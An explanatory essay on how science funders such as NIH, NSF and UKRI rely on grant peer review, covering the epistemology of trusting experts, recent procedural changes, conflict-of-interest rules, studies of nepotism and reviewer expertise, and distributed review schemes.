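# Grant peer review: how science funders rely on expert judgment they cannot check

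## What a science funder hands to experts and what it keeps

In grant peer review, a research funder asks other researchers to judge proposals before it decides which ones to support. Most large public funders use some version of it. The two best-known American ones are the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical and biological research through some two dozen institutes and centres, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which covers most other science and engineering. A scientist applies with a proposal that describes the question, methods, team and cost. Reviewers who know the area criticise and rate it, often after a panel discussion, and the agency's staff then make awards based on the reviews.

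NIH's Center for Scientific Review handled 66,697 applications in 2024, according to *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, a presentation by the centre's acting director (Reed, 2026). No official could follow the science in more than a small fraction of them, but officials still have to decide which deserve money. Asking an expert they trust leaves them with a similar problem, because choosing whom to trust about the folding of membrane proteins takes some knowledge of membrane proteins.

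### Deferring to people one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers a general form of this problem, in which a layperson believes something because an expert believes it. The layperson has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that the belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. The layperson's reasons concern the expert and do not strengthen the case for the belief itself. But people who worked everything out alone would have cruder and less tested opinions, because there is far more relevant evidence than one person could master.

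Hardwig also argues that someone who cannot tell why an expert's reasons are good is badly placed to tell whether the person is an expert. A few shrewd questions will expose the obvious quacks, Hardwig thinks, but not many others. The layperson can ask around, as a patient asks a family doctor about the local cardiologists, but that means relying on someone else's judgment as well. The layperson can also raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they are any good. The one important exception Hardwig allows is that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, argues in bad faith, covers for colleagues or gives way to pressure from the field. Such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test the argument and so need not care much who made it.

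A funder is worse off than Hardwig's layperson in at least two respects. First, Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and assumes that the expert has inquired into the matter at length. A proposal describes an inquiry that nobody has carried out yet, so even a reviewer who knows the field thoroughly may be guessing about whether the experiment will work. Second, when experts disagree, Hardwig advises suspending belief or, where that is impossible, settling the question on an admittedly nonrational basis. An agency with an annual budget cannot suspend belief for long. In a December 2025 memorandum, NSF (2025) told its staff to commit as much of the year's appropriation as possible by 30 September 2026.

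Reviewers are also laypeople about some of what they read. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting its data. All the authors were experimentalists, and none could have made the changes to theory that their results might require. No single reviewer could vouch for every part of a proposal for such an experiment. NSF's *Chapter III*, the review chapter of a rulebook that NSF has since replaced, therefore calls for reviewers with complementary specialities.

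### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Hardwig described the layperson's trust as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers this too pessimistic. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons may have other reasons to trust one expert over a rival. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other third-party appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records. Funders use all five, though very unevenly.

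Written critiques and panel discussions supply the arguments. Much of their content is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. But a novice can still notice when one reviewer answers every objection and the other answers none, which suggests, though not conclusively, that the first knows more. An official at a panel meeting can pick up such signs without following the chemistry. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may also come from polish rather than knowledge, and panels have no special protection against that.

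Agreement looks like the most natural evidence of all, and funders gather it by asking several people about each proposal. How much it is worth depends on a piece of probability that Goldman works through. Suppose, to put figures on it, that a reviewer praises 80% of good proposals and 40% of poor ones. Praise from that reviewer doubles the odds that a proposal is good, because 0.8 divided by 0.4 is 2. If one proposal in five is good, the odds start at 1 to 4, and a single favourable review raises them to 1 to 2. A second reviewer with the same habits, working separately, doubles them again, to even. In general the second reviewer multiplies the odds by this ratio:

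P(second praises, given that the first praised and the proposal is good) ÷ P(second praises, given that the first praised and the proposal is poor)

If a second reviewer copies the first, both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the second opinion adds no evidence. Goldman shows that the same holds for someone who follows the first reviewer only 80% or 40% of the time, so long as they follow equally often when the first is right and when the first is wrong. The funder needs a second reviewer with some chance of catching the first one's mistakes, not a completely independent one. Goldman doubts that anyone can take even this for granted, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person or group.

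A funder can easily check an expert's credentials, such as degrees, posts and publications. Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because the authorities certify a newcomer who has mastered the methods they consider basic and accepts the facts they consider established. A panel of distinguished people may therefore share any mistakes taught in their field.

Outsiders can also get information about experts' interests fairly easily, and conflict-of-interest rules rely on it. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A funder can ask where a reviewer works and with whom they publish, but it has much more trouble with a bias that a whole discipline shares. Goldman suggests that a research community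 competing for money might habitually overstate the strength of its evidence to outsiders, or hold its own results to lax standards. This possibility is especially relevant to grant review because the people best qualified to judge proposals on a topic usually have careers that depend on the topic seeming worth funding.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers, even those the novice couldn't judge when they were given, because some questions become easier to answer with time. Hardly anyone today can say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things before they are plain to everyone has shown expertise that a novice can verify.

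Funders can seldom check a reviewer's verdict on a grant the way anyone can check a predicted eclipse. It takes specialists to judge whether a finding mattered, often for many years afterward, and a project that the funder turned down may never take place. The track records that funders look at are mostly those of the applicants. The procedures that NIH and NSF describe include no step for grading reviewers on how their earlier verdicts turned out.

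*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that Goldman's programme is unlikely to succeed. It grants that novices do badly when they try to settle an expert dispute themselves, but it sees little reason to expect that assessing the experts will reliably give them a better-justified judgment. A funder can accept some of this pessimism, because it needs only a procedure that does better over thousands of proposals than some cheaper way of choosing would, not a justified judgment about each one.

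### How NIH reviews an application

An application to NIH goes to the Center for Scientific Review, where staff assign it to a panel called a study section. Until 2025 the centre shared this work with 23 review branches inside the institutes. Reed puts the centre's share at 77% of all applications and 94% of those for the R01, NIH's standard research project grant. The institutes' branches handled most training awards, large multi-part projects and contracts, along with R01 applications that answered an institute's own calls. All 24 units followed NIH policy, but local practice varied a good deal. The largest institute branch reviewed 4,373 applications in 2024, while several reviewed fewer than 300.

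NIH announced on 6 March 2025 that it would move the institutes' reviews into the centre, and by 1 June the centre was managing every review. It took on about 30,000 more applications a year and about 250 staff. NIH made the change mainly because it was under orders to find savings, and a review cost much less at the centre than at any institute branch. Officials also wanted more consistency. The review criteria stayed the same, as NIH's *Notice to Applicants of Adjustments to Achieve Consistency in Peer Review* (2025) made clear. The institutes, which spend the money, no longer run any of the panels that judge the science. Reed maintains that the quality of review remains high, and points to the transfer of experienced staff, the continued recruitment of reviewers who had served on institute panels, and better training. Those are reasons to expect good reviews, but comparing panels' judgments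 before and after the merger would be a more direct test.

According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three panel members each write a critique of the application, covering its strengths, weaknesses and likely overall impact. Each also gives it a preliminary overall impact score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst) and rates it on separate criteria. When the panel meets, it normally discusses only the half of applications with the better average preliminary scores, although NIH temporarily cut that share after the government shutdown of autumn 2025.

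After the panel discusses an application, every member scores it, including those who wrote nothing about it, and the average becomes the final overall impact score. On a panel of twenty with three assigned reviewers, seventeen of the scores come from members who heard the discussion but did not write a critique. Goldman's point about agreement applies to these members. One who notices a flaw that all three reviewers missed adds new information, while one who just picks a number between the reviewers' scores adds very little, yet both votes count equally in the average.

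For some kinds of grant, NIH also converts the score into a percentile, which ranks the application against others the same panel recently reviewed. This adjusts for some panels being more generous than others. The scores and critiques go into a summary statement, along with an account of the discussion if the panel discussed the application. The applicant, the applicant's institution, and the program staff of the institute that might fund the application all receive the statement.

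The decision then passes back to the agency. Each institute has an advisory council of scientists and members of the public, which provides the second stage of NIH's two-stage review and can see the first panel's results. Program staff draw up a funding plan based on the summary statement, the score, and the institute's priorities and budget. In August 2026, NIH proposed withholding the score from these staff. The institute's leaders make the awards. The outside scientists therefore rate the merit of each application, but never have to say how much money a field should get or which of two equally good projects the institute needs more.

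### The Simplified Review Framework

The agency also controls the questions that reviewers answer, and in 2025 it changed them. The law names five criteria for NIH review: the significance of the research, its innovation, its approach (the design and methods), the investigators, and the environment in which they work. According to Reed, officials had long complained that reviewers dwelt on approach and neglected significance and innovation, tended to avoid risk, and gave too much weight to the reputations of investigators and institutions, making it harder for lesser-known ones to compete.

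The Simplified Review Framework applies to most research project grants with due dates from 25 January 2025, and panels first used it that summer. It folds the five criteria into three factors:

| Factor | What it combines | Question for the reviewer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research | Significance, innovation | Should it be done? | 1 to 9 |
| Rigor and feasibility | Approach | Can it be done well? | 1 to 9 |
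| Expertise and resources | Investigators, environment | Are the people and means for it in place? | One of two options |

The change in the last row is meant to reduce reputational bias. Reviewers used to grade the investigators and the environment on the full scale, which invited them to rate a celebrated laboratory above a capable one even when the project needed only capable people. Now they judge whether the team has what the project requires. NIH's *Simplifying Review of Research Project Grant Applications* lists reducing this bias as one of the framework's three aims. The others are to focus reviewers on whether the project should and can be done, and to relieve them of policy compliance checks, which NIH staff take over. NIH also gives reviewers its first explicit instruction about weighting, which is that the rating for importance limits how good the overall score can be.

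Reed offers some early evidence that the weights have moved. In an analysis of more than 123,000 applications from 2010 to 2013, each point on approach was associated with 7.6 points on the final score, which ran from 10 to 90, compared with 3.4 for significance and 1.4 for innovation. In the first round under the new framework, with 31,432 observations, each point on rigor and feasibility was associated with 0.54 points on a reviewer's overall score, which ran from 1 to 9, compared with 0.47 for importance. Approach used to count for about 1.6 times as much as significance and innovation combined, while rigor and feasibility, which replaced it, counts for about 1.15 times as much as importance, which replaced the other two. The change is in the direction NIH wanted, but the comparison is rough because the older analysis used the panel's final score and the newer one uses individual reviewers'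 scores. Some of the change must also come directly from the new instruction about importance.

The same figures are much less informative about reputation. The new factor for expertise and resources has a small coefficient, 0.11, but the coefficients for investigator and environment were also small in the older data, at 1.0 and −0.2 on the 10-to-90 scale. If a famous name swayed reviewers in those years, it probably did so mainly by improving their opinion of the approach and the significance. The same thing could happen under the new framework, because reviewers still have to consider who is applying to judge the team's expertise. A regression of overall scores on factor scores would not reveal this effect.

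### NSF and its program officers

NSF relies less on numbers and more on a single staff member, the program officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator. The program officer checks that a proposal meets the formal requirements, chooses the reviewers, reads their reviews and recommends whether to fund it. NSF may use ad hoc reviewers, who send in individual written reviews, or a panel, or both for the same proposal. Reviewers judge a project's potential to advance knowledge, which NSF calls Intellectual Merit, and its potential to benefit society, which it calls Broader Impacts. NIH reviewers give a score from 1 to 9, but NSF panelists choose one or two ratings from a list of six, according to NSF's *PES External FAQs*, so a panelist who is undecided between two ratings can record both.

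The program officer may recommend or reject a proposal regardless of its scores. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, the agency uses the reviews "along with other factors". When it assembles a portfolio, it may consider whether projects take different approaches to a question, whether a risky one could transform a field, or whether a new area needs more capacity. If two highly rated proposals describe much the same experiment, the program officer could recommend only one of them, along with a lower-rated proposal that tries something else. A division director must approve the recommendation, and only a grants officer can commit the funds. The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, defended this arrangement in 2005, describing peer review as the main driver of funding decisions and endorsing the professional judgment of program officers.

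NSF's two criteria, Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts, call for different kinds of expertise. In a survey reported by the National Science Board (2026), 96% of NSF staff found it clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, but little more than half found it clear how to assess Broader Impacts. One would expect this gap if NSF picks reviewers chiefly for their knowledge of a scientific subfield, since a polymer chemist, for example, has no special authority on what society stands to gain from polymers. The Board wants to rename Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits." According to the announcement NSF released with the report, the Board also wants more reviewers from companies, venture capital firms, and institutions and regions that now supply few.

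NSF made a larger change to its procedure in December 2025. Program officers had needed at least three reviews, or a written justification for having fewer, and a proposal usually went to three to ten people outside the agency. An NSF memorandum lowered the minimum to two and dropped the requirement for a justification. If a program officer's requests don't produce two external reviews, an NSF employee with the right knowledge and no conflict of interest may write one of the two, and that employee may be the program officer in charge of the proposal. Program officers may now also recommend an award without a panel discussion when the individual reviews support it. Panelists can no longer ask to discuss a proposal that the program officer has set aside, and most panel summaries should be three to five sentences long.

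The memorandum gives practical reasons for this. A 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of proposals and cancelled panels, NSF had far fewer staff than before, and outside reviewers were hard to find. The memorandum also claims that program officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without the usual three reviews. To the extent that this is true, NSF has less of the layperson's problem than its reliance on outsiders would suggest. But program officers also choose the reviewers. In the rare case that the memorandum describes, one person could select the only outside reviewer, write the other review and make the recommendation, which would leave only one independent check on that person's mistakes. Even in the ordinary case, the program officer has to decide between the two reviewers if they disagree.

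The public version of the rule is looser than the memorandum. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) introduces the change as allowing one of the two reviews to be internal, but the sentence it adds to the rulebook lets staff conduct reviews internally without mentioning a limit of one or rare circumstances. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported the narrower version, with at least one reviewer from outside the foundation.

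These rules may not last long, because NSF is replacing the whole rulebook. It planned to issue the new guidance in the early or middle part of the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (NSF, 2026). FASEB, a federation of American biological societies, commented on the draft over the summer. It urged NSF to keep peer review as the primary basis for awards and to limit the role of senior leaders in them (Neely, 2026, in *Washington Update*).

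### Reliability and validity

Whether a funder needs two reviews, three, or a panel of twenty depends on what it wants from the score. Researchers who study peer review distinguish between reliability and validity. Reliability is how similar the scores would be if other reviewers judged the same proposals. Validity is how well the scores measure what they are meant to, which for a funder is usually something like the later value of the research.

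A review panel might rate each proposal by the fame of the applicant's university without quite realising it. Another panel with the same habit would give almost identical scores, so the scores would be almost perfectly reliable. But if fame has nothing to do with which of these projects will produce valuable results, the scores have no validity, and the funder has paid only to learn which applicants come from famous universities. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would make the scores more consistent but no more useful.

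A funder can measure the reliability of peer review within weeks, without understanding the science, by sending the same proposals to a second set of reviewers and comparing their scores. Checking validity, meaning whether the scores predicted the value of the research, takes years. Somebody then has to judge what the research was worth, and for most projects the funder has to ask experts again.

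## Choosing reviewers and handling their conflicts of interest

A funder needs reviewers who know the subject, and those people usually know the applicant too. In a small specialty, the best-informed reviewer may have trained the applicant, been beaten to publication by them, or built a career on the theory that the project takes for granted. If the funder excludes everyone with such ties, the remaining reviewers are impartial partly because they know less. If it keeps them, it has to judge how much of their advice reflects friendship, rivalry or loyalty to a theory rather than knowledge.

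Funders often have few reviewers to choose from. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, cite a personal communication that researchers turn down nine in ten requests to review from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils. Lists of willing reviewers can also become outdated. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a check of 1,545 registered reviewers in Sardinia that found a quarter no longer did much or any research and medicine had too few reviewers. A popular call for proposals also leaves fewer experts available to review, because those who apply to it have a conflict of interest.

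### What the NIH rules exclude

NIH chooses panel members under 42 CFR 52h, a regulation from its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). The regulation lists factors to consider, including education, research experience, and awards and honours, and Goldman would call nearly all of these factors credentials. It also sets out who must recuse themselves.

A reviewer has what HHS calls a real conflict of interest if the reviewer, a close relative or a professional associate could gain any money directly from an application. Other money from the applicant or the applicant's institution counts if it exceeds $10,000 a year, including the value of shares the reviewer already owns. The limit was $5,000 until January 2004, according to Agres's *NIH revises conflict rules*. Salaried employees of the applicant's institution and anyone negotiating for a job there also have a conflict, although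 NIH can treat parts of a large organisation as separate. A professional associate is a colleague, mentor or student with whom the reviewer does research or other significant professional work, or did within the past three years. Close relatives include parents, spouses, domestic partners and children, but not siblings.

A reviewer with a real conflict of interest takes no part in reviewing the application. The same normally applies to a reviewer with an apparent conflict, meaning an interest that would make a reasonable person question the reviewer's impartiality. NIH's director can waive the rule for a real conflict if there is no other practical way to get expert advice and the conflict is too slight to compromise that advice.

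These definitions do not mention a shared school of thought, a race for the same result, or a former student who left the laboratory four years ago. A catch-all covers "any other interest" likely to bias the reviewer, and reviewers who feel unable to be objective must withdraw. But the system relies on reviewers to report such things themselves. A rival who thinks the applicant's approach is a dead end probably sees that opinion as expertise, and so has no reason to declare it.

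NIH's separate conflict-of-interest policy for research contracts leaves out some strong intellectual ties. As NIH (2014) set it out, a reviewer who wrote a research paper with a bidder in the past three years must stay out of the discussion of that bid, but one who wrote a position paper with the bidder may discuss and score it. This is a reasonable way to detect financial or career interests, since a position paper may have dozens of signatories who barely know each other. But signing one together is also one of the clearest signs that two scientists want their field to go the same way.

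Under the contract rules, someone with a real conflict over one bid generally may not review any competing bid, whereas a grant reviewer steps aside only for the application concerned. Under the regulation, a panel that meets regularly is also presumed unable to be objective about one of its own members, so NIH sends a member's application to a different panel.

These measures do little against people who break the rules on purpose. In December 2017 NIH disclosed that someone involved in its reviews had violated confidentiality, and it ordered new reviews of the applications this might have affected. *Science* reported the following March that NIH had re-evaluated 60 applications and begun disciplinary action against people who had broken its rules, apparently including applicants and reviewers who had communicated outside official channels. NIH officials described such cases as rare. They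 may be, but officials can count only the cases somebody noticed, and a private conversation between an applicant and a reviewer leaves little trace. The contract policy requires reviewers to certify before a meeting that they have declared every known conflict, and afterwards that they stayed out of the discussions they were supposed to miss. These signed statements make it easier to punish reviewers who lie, but do little to help NIH identify them.

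### A bonus that survived recusal

Recusal removes a conflicted reviewer's score, but the colleagues who remain still know whose student or collaborator they are judging. The best-known evidence that this matters is *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), a study of applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council for postdoctoral fellowships. The council refused to show Wennerås and Wold the scores until a court ruled that they were official documents.

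In the 1995 round, 62 men and 52 women applied for 20 fellowships, and 16 men and four women received them. Each application went to one of 11 committees, where five reviewers gave scores from 0 to 4 for the applicant's scientific competence, the relevance of the proposal and the quality of its methods. Wennerås and Wold measured each applicant's productivity in six ways, including by adding up the impact factors of the journals that published their papers. They then estimated what else affected the competence score, using regressions that also accounted for the applicant's field, education, university and committee.

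Wennerås and Wold found that men scored 0.21 points higher than equally productive women. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than equally productive applicants without one, even though the council barred that member from scoring them. An applicant without connections needed another 67 impact points to make up the difference, and the group's average was 40. Wennerås and Wold concluded that the other members, who were supposed to be neutral, were raising their own scores to compensate.

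The estimate of the connection bonus is based on only about 14 applicants, the 12% of women and 13% of men who had a tie to a committee member. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 29 to 105 impact points, so an effect is likely but its size is uncertain. Connected applicants had also published more on average. The regression adjusts for that, but it cannot adjust for abilities that a publication list doesn't show. Committee members may have learned from their colleague that an applicant was unusually good in the laboratory, and at least part of the bonus would then come from information about the applicant's ability.

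Sandström and Hällsten (2008), in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review*, examined newer applications to the same Swedish medical research funding system and found that applicants with ties to reviewers still had an advantage, but men no longer did. After adjusting for differences between committees and between fields in how often papers are cited, they found that women received scores about 10% higher than comparable men, and applicants of either sex with a tie to a reviewer received a bonus of about 15%. Sandström and Thelwall have recently had AI models score the applications that Wennerås and Wold studied.

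### Should a funder exclude everyone close?

To decide whether to exclude close reviewers, a funder needs to separate favouritism from knowledge. The Swedish data don't allow this. The economist Danielle Li tried to do it with NIH records in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017). The paper went through several versions before publication, and the detailed figures below come from a draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013).

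Li starts with a model in which a committee funds a project only if it expects the project's quality to exceed a threshold, U, the value of spending the money elsewhere. A reviewer knows more about the project than the committee, but gets an extra personal benefit, B, if a project in their own area wins. The reviewer will therefore recommend any project in that area whose expected quality is above U − B. The committee knows this and has to decide whether the recommendation is still worth following.

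Suppose that quality, as the reviewer sees it, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 16, and that U is 10. A reviewer with a bias of 1 recommends everything above 9. Those projects have an average quality of 12.5, so the committee should follow the advice, although it will fund a few projects between 9 and 10 that it should have refused. A reviewer with a bias of 7 recommends everything above 3. The average is then only 9.5, so the committee should ignore the recommendation, and it loses the benefit of what the reviewer knows. Expert advice becomes less useful as bias grows, until at some point, a bias of 6 in this example, it is no use at all.

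The model implies that knowledge and favouritism can be told apart in the data. If close reviewers simply favour their own area, its applicants should do better whatever their quality. If close reviewers know more, their presence on the panel should help good applicants and hurt weak ones.

Li tested this on 93,558 NIH applications, of which 24,404 had been funded, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH panels have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary ones. The two groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members assess more applications and have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. Simply comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would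 have been misleading, because better scientists get more citations.

Measuring the quality of rejected applications was harder. Applicants for large NIH grants often propose work they have nearly finished, and tend to publish it even if NIH turns them down. Li therefore counted citations to papers the applicant published on the proposed topic within a year of the review, too early for the grant to have paid for them.

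Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, roughly as much as an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But panels were also better at judging these applicants. The link between an application's quality and its chance of funding was over 50% stronger when a permanent member had cited the applicant. When Li compared applications by the same person at different meetings, quality hardly predicted funding unless someone on the panel had cited the applicant.

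To see which effect mattered more, Li estimated what NIH would have funded if its panels had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded projects would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations. By this measure, the knowledge that came with closeness improved NIH's choices slightly more than favouritism harmed them. Excluding all reviewers close to an applicant would therefore have made the choices fairer to outsiders but slightly reduced the output of the funded research.

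The published abstract concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The estimate of how much closeness improved panels' judgment also fell between versions of the paper, from over 50% in the 2013 draft to 30% in the 2015 version that Gallo and colleagues cite. Citations are also an imperfect measure of how well panels chose, because scientists who favour each other's applications may also cite each other's papers, which would make their favourites look like good choices. Li points out that a funder may also care about things citations don't measure, such as bringing in people from less connected institutions. Data on applicants also leave out people who never enter the field. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worries that a student from a minority or a rural college might look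 at a clubby field and decide not to join it.

NIH's conflict rules had already removed applicants' colleagues, co-authors and advisers from these panels, so Li was studying only the intellectual closeness that the rules allow. The results are a reason not to ban reviewers who work on the same problem as the applicant, but they don't justify readmitting the applicant's collaborators, who might well be too biased to give useful advice.

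Li's figures also suggest that a funder could gain more by improving its worst panels than by adjusting its rules about reviewers' closeness to applicants. At the median panel, an application one standard deviation better than another was about 6.3% more likely to be funded, compared with 13.3% at the 75th percentile. In the bottom quarter or so of panels, better applications were slightly less likely to be funded. Removing the effect of close reviewers lowered the median figure to 4.7%, a small change compared with the differences between panels.

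### Specialists can be harsher

Other research has found that reviewers who know a topic well judge applications on it more harshly, which seems to contradict Li. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) analysed 1,450 reviews that 1,044 reviewers wrote of 725 biomedical applications between 2009 and 2012. Two reviewers read each application and never discussed it. They scored its merit from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and rated their own expertise in its subject on a similar scale.

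The more expert the reviewers considered themselves, the worse the scores they gave. Scores differed by 0.84 points between the lowest and highest levels of self-rated expertise. That is about the distance between the average score, 2.77, and the cutoff for the top 15% of applications, 2.0 (lower scores are better). Expertise mattered less when the reviewer or the applicant was senior.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had found the same pattern in an experiment that assigned reviewers at random and hid the applicants' names. This is valuable support because, as Boudreau (2026) notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, little research has tested cause and effect in peer review. Both teams think that specialists are harsher because they notice more weaknesses. They doubt that rivalry is the reason, partly because scores worsen steadily with expertise instead of dropping sharply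 among the closest reviewers. That is only weak evidence, since competition might also increase steadily as two people's work gets closer.

Li and Gallo can both be right, because they measured different kinds of closeness. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has found that person's work useful and may know the laboratory behind it. A reviewer who only works on the same topic may have no particular regard for the applicant, but does know which reagents fail and which controls are missing. Li also looked at the decisions of whole panels after discussion, while Gallo and colleagues looked at individual reviewers working alone.

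Gallo and colleagues had no information about what the projects later achieved, so they could not tell whether the experts' harsher scores were more accurate. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because pairs of highly expert reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund no more often than less expert pairs did. Even if the specialists are right, a funder has a problem when only some proposals get them. A proposal in a crowded field may receive two experts who find every flaw, while one in an obscure field looks better because its two generalists find only half. Asking reviewers to rate their expertise on each proposal takes little effort and at least shows the funder where this might be happening.

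### Letting the applicants review each other

Distributed peer review addresses the shortage of reviewers differently, by having the applicants to a call review one another's proposals. Each extra application then brings an extra reviewer. But every reviewer also has a stake in the outcome, which NIH's contract rules were written to prevent.

The design comes from astronomy. Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 applications for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory, and began thinking about better ways to do it. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposes sending each applicant a small number, m, of other applications from the same subfield. Applicants declare any personal or institutional conflicts and receive replacements for the applications affected. They then rank the set, and anyone who misses the deadline has their own application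 disqualified. Each reviewer's top choice earns m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to 0, and the totals give an overall ranking.

Applicants who review their rivals can gain by ranking strong proposals last, though how much they gain depends on the size of the competition. In a group of 30, a reviewer who ranks seven proposals is judging about a quarter of their competitors. *Community review* found some sign of this problem in grant rounds run by JOGL, an open-science community, where 65% of the reviewers were also applicants. These reviewers gave significantly lower scores than the others did. Rivalry may explain only part of the gap, because the applicants also knew less about the projects they were scoring, and less expert reviewers gave slightly lower scores in these rounds, the reverse of what Gallo and colleagues found.

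Merrifield and Saari's answer was to reward good reviewing. They compare each reviewer's ranking with the order in which the same m proposals finished overall, and calculate:

Q = 1 − (sum of the differences in rank) ÷ (m² ÷ 2, rounded down)

Suppose four proposals finished in the order A, B, C, D. A reviewer who ranked them B, A, C, D was one place out on two of them, so the differences add up to 2. Half of 4² is 8, so Q is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. A reviewer who ranked them in reverse order has differences of 3, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 8 and give a Q of 0. Applicants with a high Q move a few places up the final list, and those with a low Q move down. This affects funding only for proposals near the cut-off, where Merrifield and Saari consider the choice fairly arbitrary anyway.

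They tested the idea in a simulation with 100 applicants, assuming that 85% of reviewers were competent, 10% ranked at random and 5% deliberately reversed their rankings. Q separated the three groups fairly well, and removing the worst reviewers improved the final list. But every simulated proposal had a true rank that competent reviewers could estimate to within ten places, which a real funder cannot assume. If most reviewers share a mistaken view, a reviewer who recognizes the mistake gets a low Q.

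Under this method, reviewers are even told to rank proposals as they think the community would, not by their own preferences. As Goldman's argument about agreement showed, a second opinion is valuable because it might catch an error in the first. Rewarding reviewers for predicting each other discourages them from catching such errors. NSF tried a version of this design with groups of 25 to 40 proposals and a bonus for reviewers whose ratings matched the others'. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) warned that the bonus would discourage reviewers from supporting a risky proposal if they expected the group to dislike it, and that applicants would respond by submitting safer ones.

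A funder can also remove the incentive without rewarding agreement. It could split the applicants into two pools, fix the number of awards for each pool in advance, and have each pool review the other's proposals. Reviewers then can't affect their own chances by what they write. The drawback is that if most of the best proposals land in one pool, some of them will lose to weaker ones in the other. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018), which studies the same problem for papers at academic conferences, points out that removing the incentive is not enough, because a procedure that ignored the reviews and gave every paper a fixed, arbitrary mark would also do that.

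The largest test of distributed review so far is at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile that receives about 1,700 proposals a year and has time for fewer than one in seven. By 2019 it needed 158 reviewers on 25 panels, each reading about 100 proposals. It moved most proposals to distributed review in 2021 and nearly all the next year. Each applicant now names a member of their team, who may be a graduate student, to rank ten proposals. Each proposal gets ten reviews from people who do not know who submitted it. Reviewers can read one another's comments and revise their rankings, but they do not meet. ALMA kept Merrifield and Saari's penalty for not reviewing, but its procedure has no bonus for matching the consensus.

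Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared eight rounds of panel review with five of distributed review, covering more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. The broad patterns stayed much the same. Proposals from North America and Europe ranked above average under both systems and those from Chile and East Asia ranked below, although East Asian proposals did better under distributed review. The range of science among the top-ranked proposals was also similar. Reviewers disagreed widely about individual proposals under both systems, and panel discussion had only partly reduced the disagreement. Reviewers rated most of the comments written in 2025 as adequate or better and 10% as poor, with students' comments doing as well as senior astronomers'.

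These results suggest that ALMA lost little by giving up its panels, whose meetings had required a lot of travel and time. They don't show that panels would have picked the same proposals, because ALMA never used both systems on the same set. ALMA also began hiding applicants' identities from reviewers when it introduced distributed review. If one change made the rankings fairer and the other made them less fair, the comparison could show no difference. Averages by region or gender also would not reveal reviewers who mark down close rivals. Reviewers at ALMA have little reason to do this, since each ranks ten proposals out of about 1,600, but the risk is greater at a research council with 40 applicants for five grants.

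In September 2026 UKRI announced that it would use distributed review more widely for suitable calls with many applicants, after trials at the Economic and Social Research Council and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council. It called the trials promising but didn't include any results in the announcement. UKRI wants to cut the time it takes to process applications by at least half by 2031, while some of its calls face very high demand. Salmon (2026) notes in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that people blame this demand partly on AI making applications easier to write and partly on tighter budgets. Distributed review is attractive in these circumstances because the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. But applicants would be showing unpublished plans to the people best placed to use them, so UKRI will need strong confidentiality rules as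 well as protection against tactical scoring.

### A procedure for a funder

The evidence supports roughly the following procedure, though parts of it are a matter of judgment. Before assigning a proposal, the funder asks each candidate reviewer about money, employment and family, including siblings. It also asks about joint papers and supervision, with dates, so that staff still see ties older than three years. It then asks whether the reviewer has work under way or an application pending that competes with the proposal, and whether they have publicly supported or attacked its approach, neither of which the NIH definitions cover. Finally, reviewers rate their own expertise on the proposal. Staff can check the answers about co-authorship against publication databases without knowing the science.

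| Reviewer's relationship to the proposal | What the funder does |
|---|---|
| Could gain money or a job from it; family; current or recent collaborator, mentor or student | Recuses the reviewer |
| Competes for the same award or is racing for the same result | Recuses the reviewer, or in distributed review puts the two in separate pools |
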